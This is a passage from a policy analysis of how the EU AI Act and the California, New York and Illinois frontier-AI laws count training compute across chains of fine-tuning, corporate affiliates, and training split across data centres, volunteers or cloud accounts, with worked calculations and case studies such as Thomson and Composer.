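| Second company | 1.5 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| Third company | 1.95 × 10^24 | 30% | 39% | 8.45 × 10^24 |
| Fourth company | 2.54 × 10^24 | 30% | 51% | 1.10 × 10^25 |

If each of the three modifiers compares its training compute with that of the model it received, none meets the criterion, so none would have to document its training as a provider. Yet the final model's total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the modifiers contributed more than half of it. More companies could continue training the model in the same way, so the total has no upper limit.

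The result depends on which model counts as the "original". The obvious candidate is the model that the company modified, since the Commission wants to know how much the modification changed it. But the guidelines also refer to "the provider of the original model", and in this chain only the first developer is a provider. If each company must compare its added compute with that of the first model, the third company has added 39% and becomes a provider. A chain would be harder to build under this reading but still possible, since four companies could each add 1.5 × 10^24, or 30% of the first model's compute, and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25.

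A stricter reading would add up all modifications since the last company that counted as a provider. The second and third companies together add 3.45 × 10^24 FLOP, or 69% of the first model's training compute, so the third company would become the provider of the resulting model. This would prevent long chains of modifications with no new provider, but the guidelines don't require it, and each company would need records from all the earlier ones.

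The same problem can arise with only one modifier. If B trains on 3 trillion tokens in spring and another 3 trillion in autumn, it adds 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of A's original training compute. If each round is instead measured against the compute already used to train the model, the first adds 20% and the second about 17%. The guidelines do not specify whether to combine the rounds. Combining them makes more sense, because the finished model is equally different from A's whether or not B paused.

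### When the original figure is unknown

If A hasn't disclosed its training compute and B can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. If the original model has systemic risk, B meets the criterion when its further training uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

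This reverses the result for B. A's model is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the lower number applies, and B's 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP is about 54 times that number. B becomes a provider because A didn't disclose how long it trained the model. B could train on only about 56 billion tokens before meeting the criterion, compared with 5 trillion if it had A's figure.

The replacement numbers are set as if the original model had only just reached the threshold for its class. This makes a large difference for ordinary models, whose training can have used anything from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. It also brings back the problem that the fraction was meant to solve, because a fixed number is harder on companies that modify larger models. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gnani.AI continued training Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Nano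 to improve it in eight Indian languages. Gnani's model uses only about 3.3 billion parameters for each token, so the company could train it on about 1.7 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as B, before reaching 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

B can avoid the replacement number if it can estimate A's compute. The published weights show that the model has 100 billion parameters, so B only needs a reasonable estimate of the number of training tokens. If B has good reason to believe that A used between 11 and 19 trillion tokens, A's total was between 6.6 × 10^24 and 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of even the lower figure is 2.2 × 10^24, more than B used. But if B has no basis for a range, it may have no right to ask A for the figure, because providers of ordinary open-source models are exempt from the duty to give documentation to companies that build on them.

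Once B is a provider, it also has to check whether its model has passed 10^25, which requires knowing whether A used more than 8.2 × 10^24. The guidelines contain no replacement number for that calculation.

### How the Commission could close the gap

B cannot rely on the 20% figure alone, because the one-third criterion is only indicative. The underlying test is whether B significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission would assess this case by case. If B's training took the model from mediocre at programming to one of the best available, the Commission could treat B as the provider even though B used less than a third of A's compute.

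The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. This power doesn't depend on compute, so the Commission could use it for the last model in the chain above. But systemic-risk duties fall on a model's provider, and designation alone doesn't determine who the provider is. The Commission would probably still have to show that the last company had made a significant change or met the Act's general definition of a provider.

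These powers make it risky for a company to use the gap deliberately, but they don't give an honest modifier a clear answer in advance. Testing how the model has changed might help. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, was one of several studies that informed the guidelines (European Commission, 2025). It describes two approaches. Evaluators can compare the original and modified models directly, by their capabilities or their answers to individual questions, or use indirect measures such as the amount of compute or data.

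The direct comparisons can give conflicting results. After Gnani trained its model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and instruction-following, the model answered 91.7% of questions about Indian-language texts in English, up from 8.7%, according to Raj and colleagues. Comparing individual answers would show a drastic change. But when the model answered in the right script, it was correct about twice as often as before, so it probably hadn't lost the ability to read those languages.

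### Thomson: a large change with little compute

The Thomson models show how the criterion works with real figures. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, built Thomson-1.0-Large by continuing the training of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base model has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) calculates the compute of each stage of this additional training with the Commission's chip formula.

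| Stage | Nvidia B200 chips | Utilisation | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers, two rounds | 64 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 208, plus 32 for scoring | 35% | 4.3 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 224, plus 32 for scoring | 56% | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Total | | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

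The total may be too high. Chen and colleagues took the utilisation figures from the training of their smaller model, and the 85% figure is far above the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues call typical. At 40% utilisation for the first stage, the total would be about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The original total also includes 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP for language models scoring answers during reinforcement learning. Under the narrower definition for ordinary models, that compute arguably does not count because it does not directly update Thomson's weights.

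Chen and colleagues compare their total only with the 10^25 threshold and conclude that the model is well below it. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the Qwen weights, which the annex counts. The conclusion is probably still right, because the base model has 17 billion active parameters and Alibaba would have had to train it on about 94 trillion tokens to bring the combined total to 10^25.

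The one-third criterion is harder to apply because Chen and colleagues give no figure for the base model's compute. Thomson Reuters would meet the criterion if the base model took less than 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or about 13.5 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as the developers of two small models in the Commission's examples did, the base model took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and Thomson Reuters added only 12.5%. If Thomson Reuters could not estimate the figure and the base was an ordinary model, the replacement threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply. Thomson Reuters used about 14 times that much, so it would count as a provider.

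Thomson also shows that a small share of the compute doesn't guarantee a small change. On the developers' own tests, it averaged 78.5%, compared with 73.0% for the base model. Its score on a test of longer legal tasks rose from 70.6% to 85.7%, while its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. Chen and colleagues compare the overall improvement to as much as seven months of progress at the best-funded AI companies. Developers have an interest in reporting large gains, but if these results hold up, Thomson Reuters could have made a significant change with much less than a third of the original compute.

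Safety can change with even less training. A joint laboratory of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London used about 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP to give the same Qwen model different values. The resulting model, Snowdon-1.0-Large, scored 85.3% on political neutrality, up from 51.5%, but its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9% to 78.8%. The training took about 210 chip-hours, about a thousandth of the compute later used for Thomson. No plausible compute threshold would cover a modification that small, so the Commission would have to find it by testing the model.

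### Composer: most of the compute came later

Other companies now use more compute to continue a model's training than the original developer used. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2.5 coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the model's compute to Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning. That leaves 15% for the base model, so Cursor used about 5.7 times the original compute, or 17 times what the criterion requires.

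The earlier Composer 2 also used Kimi K2.5. In a post quoted by Digital Applied (2026), Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base. By that figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original developer. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead describes the share as a quarter of the "pretraining", which doesn't match the quoted post.

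A modifier's share is enough to apply the criterion, even if the total is secret. Testing Composer 2.5 against 10^25 FLOP, however, requires an estimate of the total. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2, with about 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied. This gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's chart attributes 7.5% of the compute to Kimi K2 and another 7.5% to the training that turned it into K2.5. If the 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP is 7.5% of the total, the total for Composer 2.5 is about 4.0 × 10^25. Even if it is the full 15%, the total is about 2.0 × 10^25.

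Both estimates are above the systemic-risk threshold, but they are rough because Cursor has not published a total and may have included compute that the Commission would exclude. Cursor could also argue that Composer, as a specialised coding model, is not general-purpose. The Commission treats code as a kind of text, so Composer would meet the indicative criterion for a general-purpose model. Cursor would then have to show that Composer can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks.

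Anyone applying the criterion also has to know that there was an original model. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. The Decoder reports that the connection came out only after Moonshot employees examined the model. Moonshot then confirmed, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that Cursor had continued Kimi's pre-training and added reinforcement learning. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake, and the company named the base model when it released Composer 2.5.

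## The United States: from a single run to later training added on

The US threshold is 10^26 operations, so this section uses the larger version of the running example. Company A trains the 300-billion-parameter model with 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Then A or another company, B, trains it on another 10 trillion tokens, which adds 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26. The US rules of 2023 and 2024 left it unclear whether to add the two figures. The state laws that followed add them if one company does all the training, but probably cover neither company if two share it.

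### Counting by the run

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, whether the arithmetic was on whole numbers or in floating point. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The threshold did not mention fine-tuning. "Trained" could refer to all the computing behind the weights, which puts the example model above the threshold at 1.08 × 10^26 operations, or only to the main run, which puts it below at 9.0 × 10^25.

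In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have to notify the department each quarter if they had conducted, or planned to conduct within six months, "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". The proposal defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and its examples included reinforcement learning during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore clearly counted as training, but the proposal did not require companies to add together the operations used in separate runs.

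A could have argued that its two rounds were separate runs, neither large enough to report. The department could have replied that both belonged to one long process, especially if A had planned them together. A's argument fits the words "any AI model training run" better. A developer who wanted to avoid reporting could have planned two runs of 5.4 × 10^25 operations each.

The proposal would also have required owners of very large computing clusters to report, whatever they trained. It covered machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second with a combined peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100 chips at the 16-bit speed used earlier. But A could train its model to 9.0 × 10^25 operations in about 64 days on 40,960 H100s, so the cluster rule would not have applied to A either. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued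 a final rule.

### California's separate threshold for fine-tuning

California's legislature tried a different approach in SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A model with less fine-tuning than that counted as a derivative of the original model, whose developer had to take reasonable care over derivatives too.

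California's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was 30% of the compute for a model trained with exactly 10^26, close to the EU's one-third criterion. But because California's threshold was fixed, a company would have reached it by adding only 3% to the compute of a model trained with 10^27 operations.

SB 1047 would probably not have covered the example model. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, training it to 1.08 × 10^26 would cost about $76 million, below the $100 million minimum. That estimate is optimistic, so a developer paying more could have met both the compute and cost thresholds. If B did the extra training, the fine-tuning threshold would not have applied either, even if B had added 5 × 10^25 operations, because A's model, at 9.0 × 10^25, was not a covered model.

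Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened an expert group to advise on regulating frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The law he signed a year later has no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning and no cost test.

### SB 53 adds the later training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model using the executive order's wording about 10^26 operations. It also specifies, as the order did not, that this quantity includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

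If A does all the training, the total is 1.08 × 10^26 operations and the finished model is a frontier model. It crosses the threshold after about 5.6 trillion of the extra 10 trillion tokens. The first round counts even though the model was below the threshold when the second began, because the clause refers to a preceding *foundation* model, which has no minimum compute. Renaming the later version or waiting a year before resuming doesn't change the total.

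In California, a frontier developer is somebody who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training", and intended compute counts as well as compute already used. If A planned both rounds from the beginning, it was a frontier developer from the start of the first. If it decided on the second round later, it most plausibly became one when it started that round. Unlike the EU, California does not require a notice at that point. By the time A deploys the new version, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

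After that, A needs a new report only for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. This test is separate from the one for "material" modifications, which determines whether a modification adds to the compute total. The statute defines neither "substantially" nor "material", but large developers have to publish their own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification.

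### Whose compute counts

The case is harder if A stops at 9.0 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and B then continues training for its own purposes. A has not trained a frontier model. B's model took 1.08 × 10^26 operations in total, counting A's training, but B performed only 1.8 × 10^25 of them.

Under SB 53, B's model may be a frontier model even though B is not a frontier developer. The counting clause refers to "the original training run" without requiring that the same company carried it out, so B's model arguably qualifies. But to be a frontier developer, B must have trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and B has used less than a fifth of that amount.

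B did not use A's chips, which weighs against including A's original run in B's total. The one textual argument for including it is that the developer definition refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the counting clause. If that clause brings in A's run, perhaps B's total includes it too. But this reading would make the words about the person's own use pointless, since anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically satisfy them.

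The rest of the statute also supports the narrower reading. When the California Legislature asked the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions, it described the target as developers "who are themselves at the frontier". In its findings, the Legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and accepts that their models may later need additional legislation. So the finished model in the example probably has no frontier developer, and neither A nor B has to publish a report about it.

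Commentary by lawyers does not resolve this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* correctly describes a model's count as cumulative across initial training and later modifications, but does not say whose compute makes a company a developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which discusses New York's nearly identical wording, concludes that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. That exclusion does not cover B, which retrains the weights.

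The lineage total can still matter if B is a frontier developer for some other reason. Suppose B has also trained an unrelated model from scratch with 2.0 × 10^26 operations. That makes B a frontier developer, so it has to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. If A's original run counts, B has to publish a report for the model it built on A's weights. A rival that did the same work on A's weights but had no large model of its own would not have to publish one.

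The count is less clear when a third company trains the model further. Suppose A trains a model with 5.0 × 10^25 operations, B adds 3.0 × 10^25, and company C adds another 3.0 × 10^25. The total across all three is 1.1 × 10^26. But the clause adds only modifications that "the developer" applies. If that means C, the count includes the original run and C's own work, or 8.0 × 10^25, and leaves out B's contribution. The legislature probably did not want that result. A court could avoid it by including all the training behind the weights that C received, since the clause lists what the total must include but is not written as a complete list.

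### Sister companies and consortia

A corporate group might divide the training between two subsidiaries. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together but has no such rule for their compute. If A and B belong to the same parent, a literal reading leaves each below 10^26 operations. The state's Attorney General could answer that the parent directed both rounds and is therefore the person that trained the model. That argument would depend on evidence of who made the decisions, and SB 53's chapter on frontier models does not define "person".

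The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is firmer on this point because its definition of "person" includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". Two sister companies following one training plan would easily fit that description, as would three organisations that agree to contribute 3.6 × 10^25 operations each. B would not fit if it only downloaded A's published weights, because publishing weights is not an agreement to train a model together.

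### What "material" excludes

The list in SB 53 ends with "other material modifications", which implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are material and always count. A developer could also read "material" as limiting the whole list, so a minor fine-tune would not count. The choice between these readings rarely changes the total much. A fine-tune that takes 10^22 operations is a ten-thousandth of the threshold, and converting the weights to a smaller number format takes far fewer. The list does not name further pre-training, but training on another 10 trillion tokens, a fifth as many as in the original run, must be a material modification.

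Many small modifications could add up. A developer might update its model every week, using 0.1% of the original compute each time, and argue that none of the updates is material. After two years, the updates would have added more than 10%, enough to take the model from 9.0 × 10^25 to about 9.9 × 10^25. Listing fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately seems meant to prevent this argument.

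A larger uncertainty is whether SB 53 counts compute that doesn't modify a model. The EU counts the generation of private synthetic data, but SB 53 doesn't mention it, and generating practice problems doesn't modify the model that later trains on them. Suppose A uses 1.0 × 10^25 operations to generate such problems and 3.0 × 10^24 to train on the best ones. With the original 9.0 × 10^25, the total under the EU's method is 1.03 × 10^26. Counting only the training gives 9.3 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. Because SB 53's list is not exclusive, a regulator could argue that A "used" the generating compute to train the model, but that is a weaker basis for counting it than the EU's explicit rule.

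SB 53 also lacks the EU's rule that everything a provider does after pre-training begins belongs to one model. This helps a developer that abandons a round of training and returns to an earlier checkpoint, because in the EU that rule is one of the main arguments for counting the abandoned round.

### What the revenue condition removes

The strictest duties in SB 53 apply to a *large* frontier developer, which is one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. A smaller frontier developer must still publish the basic report, disclose serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

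B's revenue matters only if B passes the compute test. On the narrower reading, a company with $50 billion in revenue that adds 1.8 × 10^25 operations to A's model is not a frontier developer, so it cannot be a large frontier developer. If B instead adds 1.1 × 10^26 operations of its own, it becomes a frontier developer, and its revenue determines which duties apply. With $200 million in revenue and no large affiliates, it is exempt from the safety framework and risk assessment requirements.

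Enforcement against smaller developers is limited too. SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, although some of the duties apply to every developer above the compute threshold. Employees can sue any frontier developer that breaks the whistleblower rules. A company that appears to be small may still face the civil penalty if it has misreported its revenue or if it belongs to a larger group, since affiliates' revenue counts.

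The revenue test can also change a company's duties without any new training. Suppose B earns $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027, and passes the compute test in 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028, even though its model's weights and training history have not changed.

### New York drops its distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train, as well as models made from a frontier model through knowledge distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists among the criteria that the developer had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

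The amending act removed the distillation clause when it repealed the whole article and replaced it with definitions that follow California's almost word for word. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause. A student model now qualifies only if its own compute, counted under the general clause, exceeds 10^26 operations.

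The calculations for A and B therefore give the same results as in California, apart from the broader definition of a person. But New York requires paperwork earlier. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. If A has enough revenue, it should file before it starts the second round, not when it releases the result.

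The New York State Senate text probably does not require B to file a disclosure, although its penalty clause could suggest otherwise. That clause allows a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without the required disclosure. The act defines "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model", and the rest of the section requires only large frontier developers to file, so the wording looks like a drafting mistake.

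Academic research by accredited New York universities is exempt from the act. If three of them trained the model together as research, the act would not apply to them, even if their combined compute exceeded 10^26. The EU would look for a coordinator in the same case.

### Illinois words the developer test differently

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the enacted law keeps the 10^26 definition. The law also makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

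The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier official text, has the same counting clause and revenue condition as California's law. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" and omits the words about compute that the person "has used, or intends to use".

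The Illinois wording gives B less protection than California's. The phrase can still be read as covering only the compute B used in its own training, which is too little to meet the threshold. But it could also cover all the compute behind the model, which is enough if A's original run counts. The narrower reading fits the ordinary sense of "trains ... using", and Illinois lawmakers were plainly adapting California's law. Even so, B should check the signed text before relying on either reading.

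The audits will not help settle such cases, because only a large frontier developer has to hire an auditor. A company that decides it is below the compute threshold has no auditor to check the calculation.

### The same history in the EU

If A does all the training, the EU, California and New York all add the second round to the first. The EU's threshold is lower, so A already has systemic-risk duties there at 9.0 × 10^25, and the second round changes its total but not its category. If B continues the training and adds only 20%, it has no provider duties in the EU and is probably not a frontier developer in either state. The EU and state results differ when B adds more. The table uses the one-third criterion for the EU and the narrower reading of the state laws.

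| Compute B adds to A's 9.0 × 10^25 | Total behind the finished model | B's addition as a share of A's | EU: is B a provider? | California and New York: is B a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 | 20% | No | No |
| 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.23 × 10^26 | 37% | Yes | No |
| 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 100% | Yes | No |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 122% | Yes | Yes |

Under the EU rule, once B has changed a model enough, B becomes responsible for it, and the model's total training compute includes A's work. The state laws depend on whether B has itself done computing on the scale of a frontier developer. A company can therefore take a model trained with just under 10^26 operations, double its training compute, and remain outside the state laws, although the finished model took almost twice the threshold to train.

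The state approach is easier for B to apply because B needs only its own chip records, while in the EU it may have to estimate how many tokens A used. But the state approach is much less useful to a regulator that wants to know which models descend from more than 10^26 operations. The two approaches can also give very different results for the same model. With Composer 2.5, Cursor easily meets the EU's one-third criterion, but the model's rough total of 4.0 × 10^25 operations would be below the state threshold even if every earlier operation counted.

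### Who can clarify the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether the Legislature should change the definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the calculation is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test based on B's own compute does well on the first two. Outsiders would struggle to verify it, because they would have to separate B's training from A's when both went into the same weights file. The department can only recommend changes, so a new counting rule would need legislation.

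New York can act faster because the office that administers the RAISE Act, within the state's Department of Financial Services, can adopt rules to implement it. The office could use that power to explain "material" or to specify whose compute counts. So far the work has mostly concerned filing. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a registration portal, which companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must use by 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that the department has set quarterly deadlines for internal-risk summaries and that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The same article advises developers to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum. By early December neither state appeared to have issued guidance on inherited compute.

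The proposed RAISE Act 2.0, a new New York bill, would partly avoid the question. It would also cover developers whose spending on models passed $1 billion within three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. At Heim and Koessler's price, $1 billion would pay for about 1.4 × 10^27 operations. Splitting that work among models or runs would not lower the spending total. But the bill would not cover B unless B spent that much itself.

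Congress could also replace the state rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to override those laws has been a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also applies to developers training models above 10^26 operations. Its original text would have barred new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

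Under that outline, the federal wording on how to count compute could decide which state provisions survive. If Congress counted only single runs, a state clause that adds later training would cover more models and could reasonably be called more protective. If Congress counted the whole lineage and made the last company responsible, B would have federal duties that California and New York do not now impose. Trahan had not released the full revised text by the end of November. Democrats won both houses that month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what their AI policy will look like.

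## Runs split across cloud accounts and sites: who can add up the pieces

Splitting a run across buildings or rented machines does not change the developer's total compute under the EU or US state laws. But these laws rely on the developer to add up that compute. If it reports nothing, someone else has to notice the pieces and work out that they belong to the same run, and each cloud company or contributor usually sees only its own piece.

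### Companies that train across several sites

Most split training is open and lawful. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model on chips in several data centres. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's network was fast enough for the sites to combine their corrections at every step, so the run used ordinary data parallelism. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google did the same for a later generation, using several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres.

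The main reason to spread training further is that a developer may be unable to get enough electricity at one site. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres with fibre, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a method for training across distant data centres that uses less bandwidth and copes better with hardware failures.

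A company that owns all the sites can easily add up the run's total compute, since it planned the run and has every log. This is harder for an outsider. For example, Google is its own cloud provider, so a regulator can't check Google's figures against an independent supplier's bills.

### Training over the open internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these large companies from communities that train a model together over the internet. The contributors may be small firms or people with a single graphics card, and their connections are slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years if contributors exchanged full corrections after every step.

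Participants in a split training run can reduce how much they communicate. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies exchange updates. DiLoCo's developers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. Participants can also compress the updates, or each hold only part of the model.

The largest training run over the internet with a published token count is Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Contributors could join and leave freely, but each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 30 steps at a time, compressed their updates more than 146-fold and uploaded them to online storage, where other participants could download them. In each round, a validator program scored the updates and chose which to include.

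The table applies the short formula, 6 × P × D, to the parameter and token counts that the developers report.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 0.007% |
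| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.26% |

Covenant-72B used about a twenty-first of the compute that would meet the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Orion-100B has more parameters but used far less compute, because its developers stopped training after about two days to save money. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes the run as a demonstration that the system works, not a complete training run. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained an even larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. Its press release gives no token count, so the training compute can't be estimated from it.

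Covenant-72B is well above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but each contributor probably supplied less than that. 0G Labs counts 70 contributors, which would mean an average of about 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP each. If the model is on the EU market, it probably counts as a general-purpose model, and Covenant AI, the company that released it, is the obvious candidate for provider.

At 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, Pluralis-8B is below the Commission's indicative threshold, but it would be a harder case if it were larger. Its 330 contributing machines were mostly consumer hardware, and *Agora* (2026) reports that no single party ever held the full weights. If nobody has all the weights, the provider can't be identified by who releases them. Pluralis, the company behind the run, could still be the provider if it offered the model to users under its own name.

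### What decentralisation does to the count

Decentralised training can raise a model's compute total, because training is less efficient when participants communicate less often. Epoch AI calculates from published DiLoCo experiments that going from one participant to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. On that estimate, eight participants would need about 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP to match the example model, which took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in one place. Only the decentralised version would be above the EU threshold, although the two models would be about equally capable.

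Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall had grown fivefold a year. The decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller, and Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, estimates that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, while developers train the most advanced models on tens or hundreds of thousands.

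Public training runs are much closer to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP than to frontier runs, and the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. If compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level in March 2026, a public run would reach 10^25 FLOP around spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. Growth may well be slower, since Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B both used less compute than Covenant-72B. But Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers for protein simulations, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A network that trained a model at that speed would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 48 days.

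### Customers who divide a run between cloud accounts

These projects publish their parameter and token counts, so anyone can estimate their total compute, but a developer who wants to avoid the rules would not publish those counts. Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" for dividing or altering computing work so that each part stays under a regulatory threshold. They take the name from finance, where people split up cash payments to avoid reporting rules.

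Seferis and Fist describe three kinds of structuring. In sequential structuring, the developer divides the run into consecutive jobs, each starting from the weights saved by the previous one. In disaggregated structuring, jobs in different accounts run at the same time and share their updates. In the third kind, masking, the developer disguises training as some other kind of computing. The first two are technically the same as resuming from a checkpoint and training in parallel, which honest developers do all the time, so they count as structuring only when the developer uses them to avoid a rule.

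Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could probably detect all three, given five assumptions.

| Assumption | How far it holds, according to Seferis and Fist |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of the most advanced models | They expect this because the equipment is so expensive |
| Cloud companies can record each job's chips, duration, network traffic and energy use | Companies already collect most of this, without looking at the customer's code or data |
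| Cloud companies know who their customers are | Companies already hold names, payment details and internet addresses |
| Cloud companies share reports of large jobs with each other or a central body | Only partly in place, and the US, the EU and China would have to cooperate |
| A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months | Typical training takes about 100 days |

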